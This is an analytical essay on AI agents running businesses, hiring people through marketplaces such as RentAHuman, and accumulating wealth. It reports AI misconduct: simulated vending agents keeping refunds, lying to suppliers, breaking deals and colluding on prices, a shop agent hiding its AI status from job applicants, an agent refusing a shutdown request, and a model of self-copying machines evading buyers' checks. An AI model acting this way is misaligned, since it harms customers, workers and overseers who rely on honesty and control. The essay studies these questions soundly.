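None of these trials had a comparison group. A human with the same lease, budget and freedom to sell novelty gifts might also have lost $40,000 in five months. Andon Labs was involved in every trial and now has a product to promote. In September it announced Pion, an agent that has access to email, phone and banking and is meant to run any company.

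Andon's claims therefore need checking against the details. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Andon's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said in June that the vending business was going so well that he didn't think humans could do much better. About 25 Fortune journalists tried ordering supplies for the same conference through Vendo, another Andon agent. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and bought everything the night before. The goods arrived barely in time. Petersson conceded that the agent works well on one task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

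He also described the businesses as having no human decision-makers, while the SFGate reporter wrote that humans must approve everything Luna decides. These accounts are closer than they look because, in Fama and Jensen's terms, Luna proposes decisions and carries most of them out, and Andon Labs approves them. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that when Luna recommended firing a clerk in August, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

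### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, which lets researchers compare models under the same conditions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent manages one vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers (some of them dishonest) and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

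Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives early 2026 results of $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. That summer, three models in a test ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

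Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the version without rivals, though nobody reports a person having done so. Opus 5's balance is about 18% of that estimate, although it faced competitors. The estimate is hard to reconcile with Petersson's remark that humans couldn't do much better, unless the office machines are a much easier business than the simulated one.

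The models made some of the simulated money by cheating. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". In the summer test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Andon Labs had told models in this benchmark to do whatever it takes to maximize their bank balance, so they cheated partly because they were following a badly chosen goal. Suleyman's word "legally" matters because, in a real market, agreeing on minimum prices with competitors is illegal in itself, and the fines could easily exceed $11,182.

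The simulation also has no reporters trying to trick the agent and no staff who need a schedule, both of which caused problems in the real businesses. More importantly, the software generates the customers. A vending agent can score well by pricing drinks sensibly for people who are certain to walk past, while Luna had to work out what shoppers in one neighborhood would come in and buy. A rising Vending-Bench score is therefore good evidence that agents are getting better at managing stock and money over a long period, but only weak evidence that they can find a market.

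### Agents that need energy to keep running

In all these trials, somebody told the agent to make a profit. *AI Agent Economics* examined what agents do when nobody assigns them an economic strategy. In the main experiments, six identical agents shared a world for up to 25 days. Each began with 38 units of energy, and its balance changed daily:

tomorrow's energy = today's energy − 3 − 0.08 × model calls + rewards for work + energy received − energy given away

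An agent that ran out of energy was permanently eliminated. New energy came only from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and only one agent could work on each. Agents could also send messages, give energy away, vote and stand for office. In the 12 main worlds, they made about 23 model calls a day. At that rate, an agent that earned nothing would have lasted about eight days, while the average agent lasted 11 days.

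In a separate world with no puzzles, agents sent 83 messages and never gave one another any energy. In the 12 main worlds, which had puzzles, agents made 86 transfers of energy as gifts or loans. Of these, 34 went to agents that couldn't have covered the next day's charge, and 30 of the recipients survived it. The transfers totaled only 135 units, less than 4% of all the energy the agents started with or earned, and two of the worlds had no transfers.

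Elections mattered when the winner controlled the work. In half of the 12 worlds the elected leader assigned the puzzles, and in the other half the software assigned them at random. Leaders who assigned the puzzles gave themselves more of the work, and inequality was 0.085 higher in their worlds on an index that runs from 0 to 1 and combines access to work with energy held. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 40. These leaders also left fewer days without any work assigned. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its vote, won, and gave the puzzles to others. It later admitted it had broken its promise.

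In four more worlds, the researchers kept the energy balances but removed their effects, so an agent with no energy could carry on. Energy transfers fell to one, from 41 in the matching worlds, where agents needed energy to keep running. Agents still competed for office, and promises of work became more common.

The paper concludes that these relations were "not programmed", which is true in the narrow sense that nobody wrote a rule telling agents to lend energy to a failing neighbor or trade puzzles for votes. The researchers also tested the effect of their own wording. Removing a sentence about surviving from the standard instructions hardly changed how often agents rescued one another, and replacing political terms with neutral symbols didn't end the competition for office.

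But the researchers supplied the elections and the means to transfer energy, as well as the scarcity. The GPT and DeepSeek models behind the agents had also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which has many examples of neighbors lending to each other and politicians promising jobs for votes. When a group picks a member to hand out the work, a model can recognize an election even if nobody uses the word. Using two model families doesn't solve this, because both learned from human text. The experiment therefore can't show whether the agents discovered lending or recognized a situation in which people lend.

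A cleaner test might give agents a kind of scarcity that people have no familiar response to, though one would be hard to invent. Where the agents' behavior comes from may not matter much for predicting it, because people also learn lending from other people. It matters more for the paper's broader claim that economic life can arise from the agents' operating conditions, since most of that behavior could have come from their training.

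### Agents that are said to fund themselves

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that the New Zealander Andy Ayrey released on the social network X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. In the autumn somebody else issued a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, the bot promoted it, and admirers sent tokens to the bot's wallet. The holdings were soon worth more than $1 million on paper, and news outlets called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire. But Ayrey controlled the wallet, had shaped the bot's personality through training, and could take the bot offline. The money came from a gift and a speculative craze, so it is hardly evidence of business skill.

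EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* presents Sovra, an AI cartoonist, as a "sovereign agent" that grows its own funds and reinvests its revenue without human intervention. EigenCloud built Sovra and is developing the infrastructure for such agents, so it has a commercial interest in these claims. It gives no figures for Sovra's income or costs, so we can't tell whether Sovra earns enough to support itself.

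Sovra runs in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from people with access to the rest of the machine. If the wallet's key exists only there, nobody can copy it from the server's files. But whoever can update Sovra's code may still be able to make it send the money elsewhere, and whoever runs the computer can turn it off. EigenCloud doesn't say who, if anyone, has either power. EigenCloud built Sovra as a cartoonist, so it presumably chose the agent's original goal.

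| | Holds title | Decides | Keeps the surplus | Bears the loss | Ends served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | The companies running the trial | Claudius, with human checks | The companies | The companies | The companies' |
| Andon Market and the café | Andon Labs | Luna or Mona, with human approval at the shop | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs' |
| Truth Terminal | Probably Ayrey | The bot on its posts, Ayrey on the money | Whoever Ayrey lets have it | Ayrey, as the wallet's holder | Mainly Ayrey's |
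| Sovra, if EigenCloud's claims are right | Probably EigenCloud | Sovra | Sovra's wallet | Sovra's wallet, then anyone it can't pay | Unclear |

Only Sovra comes close to being a principal, and only if nobody can change its code. It would then control its tokens in Hart and Moore's sense, because it could stop anyone else from using them, but it still wouldn't have legal title to them. EigenCloud argues that an agent that verifiably controls a business's domain name, accounts and code can own that business in a meaningful sense, but a web host can close an account regardless of who holds the password.

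EigenCloud also wants to let investors buy tokens that represent a stake in such agents. Investors would expect a share of the profits. If the tokens gave them an enforceable right to that share, humans would again be the residual claimants, and the agent would look more like ordinary capital.

The agents' own statements are little help in determining who owns or controls a business. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna claimed to "own and operate" Andon Market and described Andon Labs as a board of advisers, but Andon Labs holds the lease and the credit card. The instructions for the first Project Vend, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, began by calling Claudius "the owner of a vending machine", but nobody at Anthropic took that as a transfer of property. When Claudius later declared that an employee had been elected the business's real chief executive, the people overseeing the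 trial reinstated Seymour Cash.

Vendo's behavior is easy to misread in the same way. A Fortune journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused, as a shop assistant would if a customer told them to close the shop. The refusal would have been worrying if Andon Labs had given the order and Vendo had been able to keep running anyway.

### Skill without ownership

If Luna had passed Suleyman's test and turned its $100,000 into $1 million, the extra $900,000 would belong to Andon Labs. A hired fund manager who made the same gain would at least collect a fee. A person who inherits $100,000 and loses it on a badly run café is still an economic principal, because ownership and the right to choose one's own goals don't depend on being good at business.

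An agent's skill affects how much its owner is willing to delegate. Anthropic kept a human check on purchases while Claudius was making bad deals. With a more reliable agent, the staff time spent on checking would be worth more than the losses it prevented, and a sensible owner would drop the check. The agent would then make more decisions on its own, but it would not own any more than before.

An agent with no backer would also need skill to cover its own costs. Suppose Andon Labs gave Mona the café and its bank balance, and the law allowed Mona to own them. On the many days when the model's fees are as high as the café's revenue, nothing would be left for rent, wages or bread. Mona would have to pay for those from the balance, and would stop being a principal when it ran out.

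## How AI agents hire and direct people

AI agents need people mainly for work that requires a body or a legal identity, and sometimes for human judgment. Mona, for example, can order coffee beans for the Stockholm café but can't make coffee, so it hired baristas.

RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026 for AI agents to book people, gives some idea of the demand. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from late May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. About 49% required work in the physical world. The share was 75% among the 72 listings whose label named an agent or bot as the requester, and 45% among those with a human label. The difference is consistent with agents hiring people for physical work, but the 72 listings came from only 20 display names, and 30 of them were for research fieldwork, so a few busy users could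 account for it.

Other tasks depend more on a person's identity than on physical work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports that over 90% of a sample of 303 RentAHuman listings from February 20 allowed remote work. Some of these listings offered $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to people who would register with a financial platform and pass its identity check, which software can't do. Signing legal documents is a similar obstacle for agents. Luna chose Andon Market's stock and prices, but Andon Labs had to sign the lease.

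RentAHuman also sells human judgment, for example by letting customers find out which of several designs people prefer. The report seller buys judgment too when it pays someone $1,000 a month to check its reports.

### Hiring someone to take a photograph

Suppose the report seller wants to know how much copper is in a storage yard. It offers $25 for a photograph. That was the median price per worker in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample.

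1. **Posting.** The agent connects to the marketplace through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link AI models to outside tools, or through the site's interface for programs. It posts the task, the place, the price and the number of workers it wants.
2. **Selection.** People apply, and the agent picks one after checking whether the site has verified their profile. It can also search profiles by skill, location and hourly rate, and book someone directly.
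3. **Instruction.** The agent tells the worker which side of the yard to photograph and by when.
4. **Proof.** The worker uploads the photograph. The agent may also want evidence of where the worker took it. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of listings asked for photos and 11% for proof of location.
5. **Payment.** The site holds the $25 in escrow, which means that neither side can spend it yet. It pays the worker once the agent or the consultant approves the photograph.
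6. **Dispute.** If the agent wrongly rejects the photograph, the consultant probably still owes the $25, because contracts made through software generally bind whoever uses it. But few people would sue over $25, so the worker depends on the marketplace to settle the matter.

Escrow protects workers only after the requester formally accepts them. Mehta and Deshkumar tested this when one of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. One attempt can't show how common this is. They also found that 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" had no worker recorded, which may mean that requesters took work without paying, or just that they closed listings they no longer needed. Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to make requesters pay or formally reject applicants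 before closing a task.

### Many profiles, few jobs

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch, and by early December 2026 it advertised more than 787,000 profiles. It had far fewer jobs. The 303 listings in February had places for 12,049 workers, because a single listing can ask for hundreds of people. Mehta and Deshkumar give two inconsistent figures for how many of these places were filled, 295 and about 100, but at least 97% were empty by either figure. The listings had attracted at least 30,000 applications, or roughly 100 for every place filled.

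By the end of May, requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare examined. A cancelled listing isn't necessarily a failed job, and neither study could observe payments. RentAHuman's homepage gives the number of profiles but not the number of paid jobs. The profiles are therefore evidence that many people would like the work, but very little evidence of how many have been paid for it.

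Its competitors had almost no listings. YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans in May. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

### Who decided to hire?

A consultant who tells an AI agent to find a photographer is hiring someone with the help of software. But if the consultant asks only for a better copper report, and the agent concludes that it needs a photographer, then the agent has decided to hire, even though the job listing could look identical in both cases.

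In February, 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for programs. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Another set included a return address that works only on the poster's own computer, so probably nobody read them before they went up. This is good evidence that software posted the listings, but a person could have decided what to ask for and used a script to post it. Workers had even less evidence, since the site labeled the requester "human" in 300 of the 303 cases.

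One listing asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes it as an example of an agent speaking for its user. Mehta and Deshkumar describe what seems to be the same listing as having no apparent human review, but David presumably knew about the plan, since he had to be at the door to collect the drink. An account called "Cursor Agent" is a more convincing example of an agent hiring without human review. It appears to have posted software and design jobs from inside a programming tool, and a developer who had asked the tool for help with code might not have known that it was looking for people to do the work.

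Andon Labs' businesses provide clearer evidence, because the company has described what it told the agents to do. Andon asked one agent, Mona, to run a profitable café and work out the details. According to an Andon employee quoted by Euronews (2026), Mona "figured out that someone needed to make the coffee", advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn, and interviewed applicants by phone. Mona decided to hire people, but only to meet a goal that Andon had set.

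### Luna as a boss

Luna recruited two full-time workers for Andon Market in much the same way. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some applicants a job after one phone call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It reasoned that saying so in the job advertisement would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". Customers got more warning from a welcome sign that announced the "First AI run store!!!", according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*. The information matters more to applicants, who, if hired, may spend 40 hours a week taking instructions from the software.

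As a manager, Luna was more forgetful than harsh. It lost the staff rota the day after opening and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. When it tried to hire a painter for the storefront, it chose one in Afghanistan. Luna also watches the shop through security cameras. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists surveillance of employees among the problems.

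The worker whom Andon Labs dismissed in August had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still suitable. Lukas Petersson of Andon said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Because humans raised the question, the case is weak evidence that an AI agent would choose to fire somebody.

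### The employer in law

Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs formally employs the people at Andon Market, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Luna can't be their employer because an employer has to be a legal person. The harder question is whether someone who takes instructions from an agent is an employee or an independent contractor, who runs their own business and sells a service.

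US law has several tests for whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. For federal taxes, the main question is whether the hirer has the right to control how the worker does the job, even if the hirer never uses that right. Under federal wage law, the question is whether the worker depends economically on the hirer or is in business for themselves. California presumes that the worker is an employee unless the hirer shows that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work.

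| | Employee | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Employer normally owes at least the minimum wage, and often overtime | Client owes the agreed fee |
| Payroll tax | Employer withholds the worker's half and pays the other half | Worker pays both halves |
| Injury at work | Employer's insurance usually pays, whoever was at fault | Worker bears the cost unless someone else is liable |

None of these tests depends on whether the instructions came from a human. If software sets the hours and checks the work, a court would most likely treat that as control by the company using it. Andon Market's clerks are clearly employees. The muralist Luna commissioned was probably a contractor, since painting murals isn't a shop's usual business. The $25 photographer would probably be a contractor under the federal tests, but the outcome under California's test is less certain, because collecting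 data is arguably part of the usual business of a firm that sells market reports.

AI agents could turn more contractors into employees. A human manager with 500 contractors can't direct every step of their work, but an agent can. YeckehZaare found that 19% of listings required work, availability or evidence on separate occasions. A client can inspect a contractor's finished work without becoming an employer, but the more an agent dictates how and when someone works, the stronger that worker's claim to be an employee.

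The worker also has one fewer person to sue. Under federal wage law, a human manager with enough control over pay and schedules can personally owe unpaid wages. Luna can't owe wages, so a clerk would have a claim only against the company and any humans who supervise Luna. That matters if the company is short of money. Suppose the report seller's company fails with $50,000 in the bank and debts of $200,000, including $3,000 owed to its checker for the last three months. US bankruptcy law puts recent wages ahead of most other unsecured debts, up to a cap, so an employee would probably receive the full $3,000. A contractor would have to share what was left with the data and compute suppliers, and would get about $700.

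The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member countries had to write into national law by December 2, 2026, goes further in some respects. If the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs a worker, the law presumes that the worker is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them.

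The directive covers platforms that organize people's work, but not sites that only display offers. RentAHuman could argue that it just brings the two sides together, but it also holds the payment and verifies profiles, which weakens that argument. The directive wouldn't normally protect the baristas in Stockholm, because a café isn't a platform. They rely on ordinary Swedish employment law instead. Petersson says the café passed an inspection by the country's labor authorities.

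### Who directs and who owns

At Andon Market, software decides when the clerk comes to work. This reverses the usual relationship between people and capital, in which a food truck's owner buys a griddle and the cook decides when to turn it on. Landymore reports that Mona sends instructions to staff at the Stockholm café over Slack.

When two visitors tried to buy two mugs at Andon Market in June, Luna was offline, and the clerk couldn't accept cash or a card because nobody had authorized it. If an ordinary cash register breaks, a shop assistant can usually write down the sale and take the money.

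The economist Paul Samuelson said in 1957 that under perfect competition it doesn't matter whether capital hires labor or labor hires capital, because each earns what it adds to production either way. It does matter when contracts are incomplete, because whoever has residual control decides what the contract leaves open. Andon Labs still has that control at Andon Market. It could have sent one email allowing the clerk to take cash, and it can replace Luna without asking Luna or the clerk.

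Some AI agents now direct people's work, although people still own the agents. Having software direct workers is only partly new, since ride-hailing apps have told drivers where to go for years. Luna and Mona went further by deciding which jobs should exist and who should have them.

### Harmless pieces of a harmful task

A person who takes instructions from an agent may not know what the work is for. Krook compares the danger to a heist film in which only the mastermind knows the whole plan. One worker might photograph a building, another might phone to ask who is on duty, and a third might collect a parcel. None of them would have reason to suspect a crime. Hiring people could also make it easier for a misaligned agent to escape human control.

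Under criminal law, a person who uses an unwitting human, called an innocent agent, to commit a crime is guilty as if they had done it themselves. An AI agent that does the same can't be guilty, because the law doesn't recognize it as having a guilty mind. If a user ordered the crime, the user is still responsible. The gap in criminal responsibility arises when the agent goes beyond a lawful instruction, or when nobody can identify the user.

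Krook would fill the gap partly by holding users and workers strictly liable, without proof of intent, when they take commonly known risks. This makes more sense for users, who choose the agent and can limit what it does, than for workers, who see only one listing and are in the worst position to discover the plan behind it.

Workers may see little of the arrangement they are part of. Mehta and Deshkumar found that an automated system had posted seven listings asking people to phone a public library and send the answers to a web address, where software collected them. Nothing suggests that this did any harm, but the callers couldn't have known whether it did.

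The usual reply is that marketplaces can require disclosure and screen listings. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules, such as flagging requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another messaging service. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers counted only one as a false alarm. That result is probably too optimistic, because they wrote the rules after labeling the same listings. Their breakdown of abuse by type also adds up to only about 35 cases, not the 51 implied by that count.

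Screening works best on listings that are suspicious on their own, such as one seeking someone to impersonate a software engineer in job interviews. It would miss a plan split into tasks that each look innocent. Telling workers that the requester is an AI wouldn't reveal the plan's purpose either, although knowing which person or company was behind the AI would help the police afterwards. The marketplace is better placed than the workers to spot such a plan because it can compare all the listings from one account. An agent could avoid this by using several accounts or marketplaces, but for now RentAHuman's competitors have hardly any listings to hide among.

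## What happens when earnings are reinvested

Luna and Mona spend money that Andon Labs provided, and neither earns enough to expand. The imaginary report seller does, since it spends $7,000 in a typical month and takes in $10,000. If it spent the whole $10,000 on the next month's compute and checking, and the extra spending brought in as much revenue per dollar, its sales would grow by 43% a month. After a year they would be about 72 times as large, at more than $700,000 a month.

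An AI agent can spend its earnings on compute to increase its own capacity for work, which a person can't do by buying more food. As *How to Count AIs* points out, an agent with more compute can run more copies of itself, take more reasoning steps and keep more in memory. Finding customers for the extra work is harder than adding the capacity to do it.

### What stops the report seller from growing

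A second copy of the agent costs another $7,000 a month, and it can't sell the same copper report to the same customers twice. Suppose it covers zinc instead and takes in $8,500. A third copy covers tin and takes in $7,200. A fourth could earn only $6,000 from bismuth, which is less than it costs, so the agent should stop at three copies. At that point its costs have tripled, while its surplus has risen only from $3,000 to $4,700.

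Meanwhile, other people can rent the same model and start selling copper reports. Entering pays as long as a newcomer can expect to take in more than $7,000, and each new seller takes customers from the others or forces prices down. Entry stops once a typical seller takes in $7,000, and by then the surplus is gone. Economists call this free entry, and it works fastest on businesses that are easy to copy. (They count a normal return on the owner's time and money as a cost, so zero profit doesn't mean that owners earn nothing.)

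Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, applies the same reasoning to agents' speed and skill, which give no agent an advantage if every agent has them. A seller can keep a profit if it has something rivals can't copy, such as exclusive data or a name customers trust. But running more copies of the agent doesn't create more exclusive data.

If many agents try to grow at once, they also bid up the price of compute. If the rent for a compute-hour rises from $3 to $4.50, the report seller's compute bill goes from $6,000 to $9,000, and the surplus disappears even if every customer stays. The extra $3,000 goes to whoever owns the chips. High rents encourage companies to make more chips, so rents may come back down, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

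Edhan and Hellman identify a related limit for the whole economy. Building more AI takes savings, and some of those come from wages. Suppose that maintaining and expanding the AI industry costs $50 billion a year, and its owners save $40 billion of what it earns. The other $10 billion has to come from workers. If automation cuts wages quickly, workers save less and the expansion runs short of money. It can continue without workers' savings only once machines and AI generate enough income to cover their own upkeep and growth.

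Some agents might still become richer than others. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that firms paying profits to households would probably lose out to firms that reinvest everything, such as those with no effective owner. Pearson similarly worries that the agents that value money most will end up holding most of it. Neither argument comes with data, and free entry weakens both, because it competes away the profits that firms would reinvest. They apply better to agents whose profits are protected from competition. Pearson also describes an agent that wants only to read Proust and would need little beyond the compute to do so.

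### How quickly a small fortune can overtake a large one

Suppose the wealth that AI agents direct grows at a rate g_A and all other wealth grows at g_H. The ratio between them then grows at the difference:

ratio after t years = ratio today × e^((g_A − g_H) × t)

Here e is about 2.718, the base for continuously compounded growth. If AI agents direct $1 for every $10,000 of other wealth, the two amounts become equal after 9.21 ÷ (g_A − g_H) years, where 9.21 is the natural logarithm of 10,000.

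| AI-directed share of all wealth | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 92 years | 18 years |
| 99% | 138 years | 28 years |

AI-directed wealth stays below 1% of the total for the first half of the time it takes to reach parity. At the slower rate, it could therefore look unimportant for decades and still be on course to overtake.

There is no good reason to assume either gap. With a 50-point gap, if other wealth grew at 3% a year and AI-directed wealth at 53%, the world's total wealth would be growing at 28% a year by the time the two were equal, a rate it has never come close to sustaining. The 10-point gap is less extreme but would have to last 92 years. A small fund can pick the best opportunities, but as it grows it has to accept ordinary ones. People could also buy shares in the same businesses or hire the same agents, and they would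 collect rent on the chips and buildings the agents used. The gap could even be negative, as it would be for an agent running the Stockholm café with its own money.

Different spending habits could more plausibly sustain a gap in growth rates. If both sides earn 6% a year, but people spend half of their return while AI agents reinvest everything, the agents' wealth grows 3 percentage points faster each year. It would then take about 307 years to match people's wealth.

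### Machines that make machines

Wealth is useful to people only if the economy makes things they want. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which people own every firm and all the electricity but end up with nothing to consume.

Each firm runs one machine, which wears out after one round of production. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets and can unplug it. The AI inside the machine decides how to split the output between new machines and consumer goods, and it copies its own code into every machine it makes. The supply of electricity is fixed, so each extra machine adds less to total output than the one before. For example, total output might be 400 × machines ÷ (machines + 100).

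| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines, each making one replacement and one unit of consumer goods. Suppose a copying error creates a few mutants that each make 1.1 machines and 0.9 units of goods. Buyers who can't tell the two kinds apart pay the same price for both and give both the same electricity. Ordinary machines only replace themselves, while the mutants grow by 10% a round. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the mutants match the ordinary machines in number after about 97 rounds. Later errors that favor copying more spread in the same way, until the machines make only machines.

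People still own the electricity at that point, but its price has fallen to zero because the firms make nothing of value to trade for it. Unplugging machines at random wouldn't help, since the machines that copy themselves most would still make up a growing share of those left. Hadfield and Koh call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, which holds that a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

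The result depends on buyers being unable to identify mutants. Ely and Szentes also consider buyers who can read a machine's code perfectly. These buyers can refuse to pay for copies of a machine that copies too much. Its owner then earns too little to justify the electricity and unplugs it, so the mutants die out. With the right prices, the efficient economy is stable.

They also find that even nearly perfect detection doesn't eliminate mutants. Suppose buyers can measure how many copies a machine made, with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and errors become steadily rarer toward that maximum. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so any reading above 1.1 exposes a mutant. A machine that makes 1.05 copies is exposed 12.5% of the time, and if buyers reject those batches, its line shrinks by about 8% a round. But a machine that makes 1.01 copies is exposed only 0.5% of the time, so its line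 still grows by about 0.5% a round. Better measurement means the surviving mutants make fewer extra copies, but it never eliminates them, and each small increase prepares the way for the next.

The proof holds only if the largest errors are vanishingly rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, 5% of the batches from the machine that makes 1.01 copies would expose it, and its line would shrink if buyers rejected those batches. The finding therefore covers bell-shaped errors, which are common, but not every kind of small error.

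A more practical objection is that buyers in the model look only at output. A real buyer can compare a program with the developer's original, bit by bit, and detect a copying error without understanding the code. That check doesn't work when an AI system trains a successor, because the successor is supposed to differ from the system that trained it. The model is therefore a better warning about AI systems that build new AI systems than about copies of the report seller.

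*The Selfish Machine* objects to evolutionary arguments of this kind. In a market, intelligent people choose which AI systems spread, and they can choose docile and obedient ones, so even ruthless competition needn't favor selfish machines. Dog breeders produced friendly dogs this way, but they could see which dogs were aggressive. The buyers in Ely and Szentes's model also want well-behaved machines, but they don't get them because they can't tell which machines are well-behaved. *The Selfish Machine* accepts that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

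### Would AIs come to own nearly everything?

In that model, the machines own nothing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers what could happen if AI systems control capital themselves. In one scenario, AI can do every essential task better than people but respects human property. People and AI systems both build up capital, and the human share of the economy gradually shrinks toward zero.

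The outcome depends on where people invest. In the scenario, the human part of the economy relies on human work and simpler AI tools, so it grows slowly. If people held shares in the faster-growing part, their wealth could grow with it.

A tiny human share of the economy also needn't mean poverty. If the economy grew 1,000-fold while the human share fell to 1%, people would have ten times as much in total as they have now. But Growiec and colleagues warn of conflict over resources that don't grow with the economy, such as land, energy and minerals.

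Defenders of AI property rights such as Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage will keep people earning. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, agrees about the short term, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as expecting AI to become "so broadly effective and so cheap" that the argument no longer applies. Even if Salib and Goldstein are right that people could still have work, people's share of wealth could shrink. The price of compute may cap wages, and a worker who saves $1,000 a year from a flat wage can't keep up with profits that compound.

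People may also keep jobs that customers value because a person does them, such as singing at a wedding. As AI makes other goods cheaper, spending can shift toward whatever stays scarce. In Growiec and colleagues' model, if some essential tasks always need people, wages settle at a stable share of income and the share paid for AI software shrinks toward zero. But services like wedding singing are essential only to customers who want them. If AIs own most of the wealth and don't want these services, the singer's fees come from other people, so human-only services only move money between people.

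Land is a better source of income, because nobody can make much more of it. If AI companies need sites for data centers and power plants, rents should rise as those companies grow, and landowners would gain without working. But many people own no land, and an owner who sells a field gives up all the later rent. In Ely and Szentes's model, people also own the scarce resource, but it ends up earning them nothing.

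Landowners would also need AIs to respect the property of people who produce nothing. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs that own property would do so. Alaska's wealth is roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. Assadi thinks the main thing stopping them is that every other owner would fear being next. He points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned crops, and output collapsed.

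That collapse happened during a civil war. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were running the farms and factories, so the collapse is weak evidence about taking property from people who do no work. Daniel Filan raised a similar objection in the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), suggesting that AIs could cut off unproductive owners without alarming productive ones. Assadi answered that each generation of AIs will become obsolete, so every AI will want a rule that protects owners who have stopped working.

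This reply fails if AIs can upgrade themselves and never expect to become obsolete. Assadi suggests that people might then be upgraded too, which is even more speculative. His argument is also weaker against gradual loss than against outright seizure. A government that answered to AIs could set a land tax too high for idle owners to pay, and slowly take their land without breaking any rule.

A government that answers to people could instead tax AI-owned wealth to slow its growth. With a 10-point gap, a 5% annual tax would halve the gap and delay parity from 92 years to about 184. The delay would be longer if people received the money and saved some of it.

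A wealth tax works only on wealth the government can reach. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares AI owners who live in a country with owners abroad. It measures inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. When the owners are residents, the index is about 0.60, and a 5% wealth tax lowers it to about 0.54. Inequality is roughly as low when the owners are foreign, but only because the profits leave the country and no resident receives them. An AI that held its wealth in digital tokens might be as hard to tax as a foreign owner.

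Growiec and colleagues recommend taxing capital such as chips and robots, or giving everyone a share of capital that they can't sell. They expect income to shift from AI software to the scarce hardware it runs on, so a tax on the use of AI models would help less in the long run. Hardware is also easier for tax officials to find than tokens. Of all the replies, taxation is the most convincing, because it doesn't depend on AIs wanting anything from people. But it works only if governments stay in charge, which Growiec and colleagues assume when they compare policies.

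### Wealth that an AI manages for people

Growiec and colleagues' scenario starts when AI systems begin administering the income from their own services, and their equations treat that income as lost to people. But an AI that administers money doesn't own it, just as a human fund manager doesn't. Software already directs trillions of dollars through index funds and automated trading, although much of that software follows fairly simple rules. The wealth formula counts a pension fund run by an AI agent as AI-directed, so AI-directed wealth could reach parity even if AIs owned none of it.

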